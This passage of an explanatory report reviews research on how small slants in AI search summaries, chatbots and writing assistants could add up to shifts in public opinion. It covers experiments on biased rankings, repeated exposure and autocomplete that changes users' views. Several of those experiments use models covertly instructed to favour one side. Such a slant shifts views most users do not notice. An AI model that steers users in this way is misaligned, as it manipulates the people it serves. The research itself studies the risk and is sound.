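# How Small Biases in AI Search, Research and Writing Tools May Add Up Across Society

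## What a small bias in an AI tool is and how it could add up

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from a very large amount of text to write text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use LLMs, as do the assistants that suggest sentences in emails and documents, and the AI summaries that search engines show above or instead of a list of links. Many people now use a few companies' models to look up facts, compare arguments and draft their own writing. If one of these models leans slightly towards one side of a contested question, its effect on one reader in one sitting is probably small. Researchers disagree about whether many such effects add up to changed opinions or wider acceptance of harmful views.

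### Slant, and where it comes from

Slant is a consistent lean in a tool's output towards one side of a contested question. A chatbot that favours landlords in one reply and tenants in the next may be unreliable, but it has no slant towards either. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is using it, also differs from slant because it pushes people with opposite views in opposite directions.

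The ranking of search results is one way a small bias can enter. Suppose a resident asks a search engine whether her town should build a bypass, and an article by the road's opponents happens to come first. According to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), LLMs that summarise several articles consistently favour the first one they receive and adopt its vocabulary and argument structure. The order of the links could therefore bias an AI summary of the results as well as affect which links she clicks.

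Wording can have the same effect even when the facts don't change. A shopper who asks for a summary of lukewarm product reviews might get one that sounds enthusiastic. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of Amazon reviews and media interviews with the originals. It found that the framing had changed, for instance from neutral to positive, in about 15% of cases for most of the models and 34.5% for the worst. Those models, which include GPT-3.5-turbo, are now old, and changes in framing amount to slant only if they run mostly in one direction.

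A tool can also introduce bias by leaving things out. Someone who reads only a summary of a long parliamentary debate cannot tell whose speeches are missing. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that LLM summaries of European Parliament debates systematically gave too little space to people who spoke in the middle of the debate.

Bias can also enter earlier, when the tool chooses its sources. A patient who asks about the side effects of a common medicine may get an answer drawn mostly from encyclopedias and government pages, with little from the forum where other patients discuss it. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) measured this kind of bias in two AI search products, Search GPT and Google's AI Overviews. Both gave too much weight to Wikipedia's content, by 2.6 percentage points in Search GPT and 5.4 in AI Overviews, while the discussion site Reddit was among the sources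 covered least relative to what they offered.

A bias can be latent or instructed, depending on where it comes from. Latent bias comes from a model's training and appears without anyone asking for it. Instructed bias is slant that an owner, operator or user has told the model to show, often through a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the operator that users normally do not see. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied both in one experiment. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise two events in American history, once with only the role of "historian and teacher", and again with instructions to take a liberal or conservative outlook. Any lean in the version without a political instruction is latent, and the other versions add an instructed lean to it.

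The terminology is not quite settled. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) introduced the phrase "latent persuasion" for the influence of a writing assistant's suggestions, but "latent" there describes how the influence works on the writer. The assistant's opinion in that experiment came from an instruction, not from training. This matters because an operator can delete an instruction in minutes, whereas a bias from training may be hard to remove and carries over into every product that uses the model.

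### Biased compared with what?

People expect a coin to land heads and tails equally often, and they call it biased if it doesn't. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, generalise this and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". On this definition, a claim of bias must specify the standard, and a violation need not be a fault. For example, AI search gives extra weight to Wikipedia, which is a bias if the standard is to treat all cited pages alike, but a reader who thinks encyclopedias are more reliable than forums may welcome it. Researchers have measured slant on contested questions against at least four baselines, which conflict with one another.

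Checking for accuracy works well for a question such as when the polls close, but it misses much of the bias that matters here, because a text can be accurate in every sentence and still favor one side through what it emphasizes. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, all versions of the summaries kept to the facts. Questions of value have no correct answer to compare with, and even on questions of fact, someone has to decide which answers count as correct. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which tests models for revisionist accounts of the past, describes its reference narratives as an approximation of current consensus among historians and acknowledges that the choice of events and sources reflects its authors' perspectives.

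Judging bias by balance doesn't require a single right answer. In its own tests of ChatGPT, OpenAI counts "asymmetric coverage" as a form of bias, meaning that a reply stresses one perspective or leaves others out when several legitimate ones exist and the user has not asked for one side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. However, one of OpenAI's own models graded the replies, and most of the replies counted were not about politics. The evaluation also excluded web search, so the figure doesn't measure bias in how sources are ranked or chosen.

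Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define political neutrality in a way that a survey can measure. Two groups on opposite sides of an issue give an answer approval scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is discarded if another gets more approval from one group without getting less from the other. Among those that remain, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the first step, a flat refusal that annoyed both sides equally could count as neutral. In a study with 7,434 American participants and 20 value-laden issues, such as abortion and gun control, answers that gave each side a short paragraph were most often the neutral ones, with an average approval gap below 5%. The models' default answers did less well. On average, those from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got more approval from liberals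 than from conservatives, and only Grok's did not, although the direction varied by issue.

Balance has its own problems, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. A midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Giving unequal arguments equal space produces "both-sidesism", in which a poorly supported claim gains credibility from appearing beside a stronger one, and somebody still has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable enough to include. Fisher and colleagues conclude that neutrality is a matter of degree, which seems right.

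A third baseline is the public's average view. Researchers put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with people's. This baseline is easy to compute, but as Stray and colleagues point out, nobody really argues that the distribution of public opinion is neutral, and it differs from country to country. The baseline would also shift if AI tools moved public opinion, so a model measured against it would look less slanted as the model's influence grew.

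The last option is to use another reference work as the baseline, as Shu and colleagues did when they compared GPT-4o's summaries with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia isn't neutral either. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) shows that the Romanian edition may describe a heroic defence of independence where the Turkish or Russian edition describes a failed rebellion or a justified annexation. But this baseline shows what changes when people who used to read one text start to read another. That often makes it the most useful comparison for studying accumulated effects, though it doesn't show which text is fairer.

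### How many people meet these tools

The best recent figures come from the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, found that 60% read AI summaries in search results, 30% do not and 10% are unsure. Among adults under 30, 72% read them, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). How often people see the summaries matters as much as how many people read them, and an August 2025 survey is more informative about frequency. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 45% of adults in that survey said they came across the summaries often or extremely often. Gottfried and colleagues also found that about half of adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily.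 About four in ten use them to look for information, but only 13% use them to get news.

AI use at work is also widespread but takes up a fairly small share of working time. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a different survey series, which found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November, but that its use took up only 6.3% of total work hours. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) notes that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, two of the activities in which a biased tool could influence them. All of these findings are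 self-reported, and people may overlook or forget an AI summary.

### Four routes from a small slant to a large effect

Accumulation means that an effect grows beyond what one exposure produces. It could happen within a single person, across a population or through people influencing one another. Decay, the fading of a change in attitude after the exposure that caused it, works against accumulation.

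Most people who think about how a small bias could add up have in mind one person encountering it repeatedly. Daniel Karell, senior author of the study of historical summaries, said in a press release on AlphaGalileo (*AI's hidden bias*) that the effects "are modest but could compound" for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. This is a conjecture, since each participant in the study took part only once. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that anyone who makes such a claim should give evidence for it, or at least reasoning that could be proved wrong.

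The usual argument that small effects add up comes from baseball. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that major-league players' batting averages explained only about 0.3% of the variation in the result of a single turn at bat. Over many turns the luck cancels out, and better hitters end up well ahead. *Meaningful Associations Redux* uses the example to show that tiny effects can matter if they accumulate systematically. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, reply that the example is in a sense rigged, because a batting average is just the combined result of single turns at bat and so explains the long-run outcome completely. Opinions have other lasting causes, such as upbringing and culture, that do not cancel out with time, so a small influence can remain small by comparison however often it recurs.

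Berggren and Flake also list forces that work against the effects of repetition: habituation (people respond less to what they have met before), counteracting responses, and homeostasis (a return towards a person's usual state). *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, a 2020 meta-analysis of research on violent video games and youth aggression, found smaller effects over longer periods, which seems consistent with such forces. Aggression is very different from opinions about tax or immigration, and experiments with repeated biased search rankings are more directly relevant, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the effects of a small bias will grow with repetition.

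A slant that reaches millions of people can also have a large total effect, even if its effect on each person never grows. In a country with hundreds of newspapers, some of their slants offset one another. Chatbot use is concentrated in fewer tools, with 44% of American adults using ChatGPT and about a quarter using Gemini, the next most popular. Fisher and colleagues suggest that diversity among AI systems could make them more neutral collectively than any one of them is alone. That would only work if the systems leaned in different directions, and four of the five that Stray and colleagues tested leaned the same way on average.

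Aspirin is the standard comparison for small effects at scale. Its correlation with avoiding heart attacks is only about 0.03, where 1 is a perfect relationship, yet it is worth taking for many people. Primbs and colleagues think the comparison is misleading. Aspirin's effect looks small because most people in the trials were never going to have a heart attack, just as a bulletproof vest looks useless in a population that hardly ever gets shot. For those at risk, the effect is substantial. For slant, then, it helps to know whether a small average effect comes from a few people who shifted a lot or many who barely shifted.

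If people pass on opinions shaped by a biased tool, the effect would reach people who don't use it. A man who drafts a post with a slanted assistant may publish a slightly different opinion from the one he started with, and his friends read the post without ever opening the assistant. How far the effect spreads depends on how strongly people influence one another. Researchers have studied this using a mathematical model of AI-edited posts in a social network.

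The slowest way for a small bias to add up is through the sources that AI tools draw on. Waters and Honenberger describe a "feedback bias" in which developers train a model partly on the output of earlier models and so magnify its errors and Anglocentric leanings. People can also create this loop by hand. If an editor pastes a slanted AI summary into an encyclopedia article, and AI search gives encyclopedias extra weight, the slant returns to readers with a more reputable source behind it. Whether any one reader's change of mind fades then matters much less, because readers keep encountering the same slant.

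### How the sums work

Studies measure opinions on different scales, so researchers convert the results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is roughly how far people's answers typically lie from the group's average. If people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and the SD is 20 points, a tool that moves the average rating by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD.

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that a person reads one slanted summary a week, that each one moves her opinion by 0.02 standard deviations (SD), and that a fixed fraction of the total shift fades before the next. The shift levels off once the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, which happens when the shift equals the weekly gain divided by the fraction that fades. That level is 0.04 SD (0.02 ÷ 0.5) if half fades each week, and 0.2 SD (0.02 ÷ 0.1) if a tenth does.

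| Share of the shift that fades between nudges | After 1 nudge | After 4 | After 10 | After 52 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.02 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |
| A tenth | 0.02 SD | 0.07 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.2 SD |
| None | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.20 SD | 1.04 SD | none |

If the effect of each nudge fades quickly, a year of exposure changes a person's opinion hardly more than a month does, but if it never fades, the same tiny nudge moves the person by a full standard deviation in a year, which would be an enormous change. The total effect therefore depends mostly on the rate of fading, which an experiment cannot measure if it records opinions only once, right after a single exposure. The model may also overstate accumulation because it assumes that the fiftieth nudge works as well as the first.

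The second illustration is a whole population whose opinions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose everyone shifts by 0.05 SD in the same direction. The share of people above the old midpoint rises from 50% to about 52%. The share with extreme views, more than 2 SD out on that side, rises from about 2.3% to 2.6%, an increase of about an eighth. If the midpoint were the line between yes and no, two points would be enough to decide a close referendum. But the people who crossed it were almost indifferent before the shift, and a similar push in the other direction would bring them back. These figures also assume that the shift reaches everyone. If it reached only the 60% who read AI summaries, the share above the midpoint would be about 51%.

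### When a view comes to seem normal

These calculations are about what people privately think. A view can also be normalised, meaning that it comes to seem common or acceptable to voice, whether or not more people hold it. A man may find a slur against immigrants as ugly as before but stop objecting to it because the summaries he reads present the sentiment behind it as one ordinary opinion among several. The reverse can also happen, when many people change their minds but nobody says so.

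There is some evidence that AI summaries can alter this sense of what others think. *First Impressions* (2026) cites experiments by Govers and colleagues in which summaries of polarised social media threads led readers to see the threads as balanced, and in which displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed made people conform more to the majority. A questionnaire about private attitudes could entirely miss the change in how readers saw the threads. To detect normalisation, researchers have to ask people what they believe others think, or observe what they are willing to say and to leave unchallenged.

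Whichever outcome is at stake, a case's value as evidence depends on how large the slant is, against which baseline, and how often people encounter it in ordinary use rather than in a laboratory. It also depends on whether people accept what the tool gives them or notice the slant and discount it, and whether any change in them is still there some weeks later.

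## Biased search rankings and repeated exposure

Researchers have been testing the effects of biased search rankings for more than a decade, since before search engines wrote AI summaries. The best-known experiments used Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looks and works much like Google. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson of the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, a nonprofit in California, created it to test whether the order of results could change how undecided people vote. They reported five experiments with 4,556 participants in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015).

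### Changing only the order

In each of the first three experiments, 102 people from the San Diego area chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to become Australia's prime minister in 2010. Few Americans had an opinion about either. Participants read short biographies, rated both candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then searched for up to 15 minutes and answered the same questions again. Everyone had access to the same 30 real search results and web pages, but one group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

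The order of search results matters because most people look only at the top of the list. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on a real search engine, the first result got 32.5% of the clicks and the second got 17.6%. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), written testimony to the US Senate that reprints the 2015 paper, suggests that people learn this habit. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people come to trust top results even on questions with no right answer. In one of Epstein's later experiments, biased political results had less influence on participants who had first seen the answers to simple questions at random places in the list.

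Epstein and Robertson also tried to hide the bias. In the second experiment they swapped the fourth result with one that favoured the other candidate, and in the third they did the same with the third result. The share of people in the biased groups who showed no awareness of the bias rose from 75% without a swap to 85% in the second experiment and 100% in the third. However, they only asked participants whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them, and looked for signs of suspicion in the written replies. They acknowledge that this probably missed some people who had noticed the bias.

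The fourth experiment repeated the third online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 general election, with 2,150 undecided voters who already knew the three main candidates well. The paper concludes that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", but this figure depends on an unusual measure.

### Vote manipulation power

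Epstein and Robertson call the measure vote manipulation power (VMP). If *p* people in the biased groups choose the favoured candidate before the search and *p′* choose that candidate afterwards, then

VMP = (*p′* − *p*) / *p* × 100.

Suppose 50 out of 100 people support a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards. The candidate's share has risen by 10 percentage points, but VMP is 20%, because the formula divides the 10 added supporters by the original 50, not by all 100 people. If support had risen from 10 people to 20, VMP would be 100% for the same 10-point rise.

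*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same measure and extended the method to topics other than elections. The participants, who had no strong beliefs about their assigned topic, searched for information on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, or whether people are born gay or choose to be. The table shows the study's results next to those of the two large 2015 experiments.

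| Topic | Chose the favoured side before | After | VMP | Rise in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian candidates (US participants) | 701 of 1,400 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 points |
| Indian candidates, during the campaign | 728 of 2,150 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 points |
| Artificial intelligence | 124 of 246 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 points |
| Fracking | 136 of 286 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 points |
| Sexual orientation | 135 of 252 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 points |

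VMP is useful for estimating the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn. In a two-candidate race that starts level, each person who switches adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other, so VMP equals the lead that the favoured candidate gains among undecided voters. Epstein and Robertson calculate the margin by multiplying VMP by the share of voters who are online and the share of those who are undecided. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 25%, the margin is 2%. With the VMP of 10.6% from India, it is at most about 0.8%, which could still decide a very close election. Both figures assume that the bias reaches every undecided voter online and that its effect lasts until they vote.

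The result from India is the most relevant to real elections, and it is well below 20%. The paper reaches 19.8% by excluding 56 people whose responses it calls "oppositional". The published figures imply that 133 people switched to the favoured candidate and 56 switched away. Some people in any survey change their answers for no particular reason, so excluding only those who switched away was bound to make the effect look larger. The paper justifies the exclusion on the grounds that a search company could avoid showing biased rankings to people likely to react against them, but the company would have to identify those people in advance.

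### When the tool gives an answer

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested direct answers, which are closer than lists of links to what AI summaries provide. In one experiment, 119 people saw an answer box above search results that alternated between the two Australian candidates. The box used blunt wording, such as "Tony Abbott is the better candidate", and produced a VMP of 38.6%. Yet it did not significantly change how much people liked or trusted the favoured candidate compared with the other. Some participants may simply have taken the box's advice on a choice they cared little about.

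Adding a biased box to search results with the same bias made little difference to VMP, which was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it. That gap could easily be due to chance. People who saw the box clicked on fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25.

A third experiment randomly assigned 1,138 people to ask a simulation of Amazon's Alexa voice assistant one, four or six questions. The two biased groups heard nearly identical answers, but with the candidates' names swapped. One group heard that Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and the other heard the reverse. VMP was 43.8% after one answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. On a scale of voting preference from −5 to +5, the average shifts were about 1.1, 2.4 and 2.5 points, so the shift was almost the same after six answers as after four.

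Suspicion also grew with the number of answers. About 5% of people reported bias after one answer, 24% after four and 41% after six. In the four-answer group, VMP was 21.7% among those who reported bias and 75.0% among those who did not. Making the second answer favour the other candidate reduced suspicion, but with six answers it also lowered VMP to 50.0%.

### Three exposures instead of one

Two studies from 2025 tested repetition more directly. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) ran three experiments with 1,488 undecided American voters in total. The first used Kadoodle and data from May 2016, when Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump were running for president. Some participants searched once and others three times, always with the same candidate favoured. Each new search mixed pages from earlier rounds with new ones.

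The second experiment used a simulated Twitter feed and the third a simulated Alexa, both with candidates from Australia's 2019 election. In each of three rounds, Twitter participants read 14 posts, including two alerts with bad news about one candidate, and Alexa participants heard biased answers to two questions they chose.

In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) had 536 participants use the search engine, the Twitter feed and the voice assistant in random order. In the biased groups, all three favoured the same Australian candidate. On Twitter, the bias was a single alert among 30 posts, which reported that the other candidate had spent taxpayers' money on a holiday in Mexico. Compared with the start, the number of people choosing the favoured candidate was 42.4% higher after the first tool, 56.5% higher after the second and 66.7% higher after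 the third.

The next table shows the share of people in the biased groups who chose the favoured candidate, with VMP in brackets. The shares are inferred from the published percentages and test statistics.

| Simulated tool | Before | After 1 exposure | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine (Clinton and Trump) | 48% | 55% (14.3%) | 57% (20.2%) | 59% (22.6%) |
| Twitter feed (Australian candidates) | 51% | 77% (49.7%) | 83% (61.8%) | 87% (69.1%) |
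| Voice assistant (Australian candidates) | 46% | 80% (72.1%) | 88% (91.2%) | 92% (98.6%) |
| All three in turn (Australian candidates) | 48% | 69% (42.4%) | 76% (56.5%) | 81% (66.7%) |

Both papers describe the effects as additive. The totals rose with each exposure, but the first exposure produced 63% to 73% of the final gain in all four cases. With the voice assistant, this was partly because hardly anyone was left to persuade. That doesn't explain the search experiment, where 41% of people still preferred the other candidate at the end. Among the 176 people in that experiment, the favoured candidate gained 12 supporters after the first search, five more after the second and two more after the third. If the gains had kept shrinking at that rate, further searches would have added only one or two people in total, however many searches there were.

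The search experiment also compared people randomly assigned to one search with people assigned to three. VMP was 11.5% in the first group and 22.6% in the second, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. However, the reported test result matches a calculation that wrongly treats VMP as a share of all 176 people in each group. The net gain was about 11 people in the first group and 19 in the second, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Repetition showed no advantage on the 11-point scale of voting preference, where the average shift was 0.62 points after one search and 0.60 after three.

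The 2022 voice-assistant experiment is better evidence that more biased content has more effect, since people who heard four answers moved about twice as far as those who heard one. But a voter who heard four different points in favour of Morrison also had more reasons to vote for him, so the larger effect may not be due to repetition.

### Why repetition can work at all

Repetition can influence people even when it gives them no new reason to favour something. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported experiments in which people saw invented words, Chinese-like characters or photographs of faces up to 25 times. They rated the ones they had seen most often more favourably. This mere exposure effect could help a candidate or company that an AI tool often mentions, even if the tool doesn't praise them.

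People also tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published an experiment in 1977 in which students attended three sessions, two weeks apart, and judged how likely plausible statements were to be true. Some statements appeared in every session. The students grew more confident in those statements, whether they were true or false, but their confidence in new statements did not rise. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The experiment is especially relevant to AI tools because someone who occasionally asks a chatbot about the same subject might also see a claim repeated weeks apart.

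Repetition can also have the opposite effect. As Epstein, Newland and Tang note, people eventually stop noticing a harmless stimulus such as traffic noise. Their experiments can't separate these processes, because each round showed people new posts, answers or web pages with the same bias.

### From a simulator to ordinary life

Most of these experiments used candidates the participants had never heard of. In the study of three tools, average familiarity was about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. In the large American experiment of 2015, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates, but only 19.3% among those who said they knew more. The two experiments with well-known politicians, one in India and one about Clinton and Trump, also produced much smaller effects than the experiments with unfamiliar Australian candidates. A person who asks a chatbot about an obscure local candidate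 or a new technology may be as easy to influence as the participants were. People may be harder to influence on abortion or immigration, because most have already heard many arguments.

People outside a laboratory also have other sources, while participants in the biased groups got nearly all their information about Morrison and Shorten from the researchers. Epstein, Newland and colleagues didn't test what happens when one tool favours one candidate and the next favours the other, but they suggest the effects might then be small or disappear.

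All three exposures took place in one session, and participants answered the same questions about the candidates up to four times. In the study of three tools, the instructions for the Twitter feed told participants to use it to "further clarify" their views and decide who deserved their vote. People who get the same question again after doing research as part of a study might reasonably think they are expected to change their answer. The control groups' answers hardly changed, which shows that repeating the questions doesn't push people towards either candidate. But this result doesn't rule out the problem, because the balanced content in those groups gave people no direction in which to change.

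The most serious gap is that researchers took every measurement within minutes of the exposure. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged in 2015 that the effect might be temporary, but speculated that hundreds of exposures would make the changed preferences stable and even stronger, as advertising does with brand preferences. Ten years later, both repetition studies list the duration of the effect as an open question.

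There is less independent replication than the papers suggest. Epstein, Newland and Tang cite 13 works as full or partial replications of the search engine effect. Epstein is the first author of six, one of which is about people's willingness to disclose personal information. The seven by other researchers cover varied subjects, including vaccination, medical treatments and rating platforms, so they are better evidence that what an algorithm puts first can influence people than of the size of the effect on votes. Both studies of repeated exposure come from Epstein's institute.

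In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), a separate group tested how biased rankings affect opinions. Participants gave an opinion, saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order, and gave their opinion again. The bias of the ranking helped predict how far opinions moved, but only when people clicked through to an article. People who click may differ from those who don't, so this doesn't prove that clicking made the difference. If it did, an AI summary that saves people from clicking would weaken the influence of the ranking beneath it, but add any slant of its own.

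### Effects measured a week later

Political scientists have studied how long the effects of partisan news last, which is slanted in a similar way but openly. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which people saw material from the conservative channel Fox News, the liberal channel MSNBC or, for comparison, a non-political source. The researchers asked participants for their opinions immediately afterward and again about a week later.

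The first experiment, on marijuana legalisation, began in November 2017 with 7,393 people. It had three waves a week apart, and participants read articles in the first two. To measure how long the effects lasted, the researchers looked at people who read an assigned article in the first week and chose their own in the second. The Fox article moved attitudes by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) in a conservative direction. The effect was about the same a week later and 0.22 SD after two weeks, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that it grew. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

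The other two experiments, in July 2021, were about breaking up large technology companies. One used pairs of articles and the other used video clips, and participants saw no more material in the second week. They chose which of nine companies the government should break up. The table shows how the average number of companies chosen changed compared with people who had seen non-political material.

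| Material | Immediately | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Fox articles | 0.21 fewer | close to zero |
| MSNBC articles | 0.17 more | 0.24 more |
| Fox video | 0.31 fewer | 0.11 fewer (could be chance) |
| MSNBC video | 0.49 more | 0.23 more |

Some effects of a few minutes' reading or viewing lasted a week, while others faded by half or disappeared. Effects on a broader score of attitudes to technology companies were weaker, and after a week none was clearly different from zero. Only 1,487 of the 3,816 people in the article experiment and 1,830 of the 3,367 in the video experiment returned for the second survey. The researchers found no sign that dropping out depended on what people had seen.

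The first experiment also tested whether a second article added to the effect of the first. Baum and colleagues found no reliable evidence that two articles had a larger effect than one. This is weak evidence against accumulation, because no combination of first and second article had more than 148 readers. Two Fox articles could have had anywhere from almost six times the effect of one to more than four times that effect in the opposite direction. The researchers calculated that settling the question would require an unrealistic number of participants, unless a second article added far more than they think plausible or single articles were much more persuasive than the ones they used.

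The two lines of research agree more closely on the effect of a single exposure than their headline figures suggest. In the experiment with Clinton and Trump, one biased search moved voting preferences by roughly 0.14 to 0.23 SD, similar to the 0.14 SD for the Fox article on marijuana. One exposure to slanted material seems to have a small but real effect when people already know something about the subject. The very large shifts come from experiments with unfamiliar foreign candidates.

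The previous section's model of weekly nudges gives a rough idea of how these effects would add up with regular exposure. About 53% of the MSNBC video's effect faded in a week, so watching a similar clip every week would eventually produce a little under twice the effect of watching one (1 ÷ 0.53). Nearly all of the Fox articles' effect faded, so reading similar articles every week would add almost nothing to the effect of reading them once. The MSNBC articles' effect didn't measurably fade, so the model gives no upper limit on how much it could grow with weekly reading.

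The model's assumption that effects fade at a constant rate may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Coppock and colleagues in which the effect fell by about half over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. If slanted AI answers work the same way, their effects could add up to a lasting change in a regular user's opinion, even though about half of each answer's initial effect soon disappears.

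## Writing assistants that suggest one side's arguments

The people in the search and news experiments were readers. People use a writing assistant while working out their own arguments, and any suggestions they accept appear under their names. A slant in those suggestions could therefore change what people write and perhaps also what they think.

Maurice Jakesch and four colleagues tested both possibilities in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, the 2023 paper that introduced the phrase "latent persuasion". They asked 1,506 Americans to reply, on an imitation of Reddit, to a post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote without help. The rest had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and offered to continue their text whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions directed the model to argue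 that social media is good for society for about half of these people and that it is bad for the others. GPT-3's suggestions tended to support the writer's view even when it opposed the assigned one, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

People who wrote with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue in favour of social media, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The positive assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, about as much as one biased search about Clinton and Trump did.

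The experiment had some limitations. The researchers didn't ask for people's opinions before the task because they worried that answering would commit people to those views. They also used only one topic, which is less divisive than many political issues. Nobody read the same arguments without the assistant, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of writing from the effect of the arguments themselves.

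### The 2026 experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) set out to fill these gaps in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, recording their plans in advance. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure for the news site PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

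In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group used what looked like an ordinary word processor, but it suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed. They could press the tab key to add a phrase or carry on typing. The phrases came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A second group wrote without help. A third group read a list of the model's arguments first, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone finished with a survey that asked about testing among several unrelated subjects, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess.

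On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. If the standard deviation was between 1 and 1.5 points, as is common on such scales, the shift was between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, which is larger than the shift in 2023.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who gave their opinions weeks before writing. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual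 punishment.

People with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while people without it did not. This is better evidence than a single survey after the task, because it compares people with themselves. It also shows that the effect isn't confined to mild or unfamiliar topics, since most Americans have heard arguments about the death penalty.

### Who noticed, and why warnings failed

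Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its slanted suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people thought the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant seemed to share their opinion, compared with 30% when it opposed them. People judge a text more critically when they disagree with it, so those who already lean the same way as a slanted assistant may resist it least. The assistant would then strengthen their views rather than reverse them.

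Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would protect them, as similar warnings have done in research on misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman, the senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, "and nothing helped." With 1,097 people across several groups and four topics, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest reduction, but it gives no sign of a large one.

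Warnings can work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them cut its effect roughly in half. Warnings may work better with chatbots because people can treat a chatbot's messages as the other side of an argument, whereas a suggestion in grey type at the cursor looks like a draft of their own next sentence. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear beside each biased suggestion to work. There is little evidence yet for either idea.

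### Why suggestions might change a writer's mind

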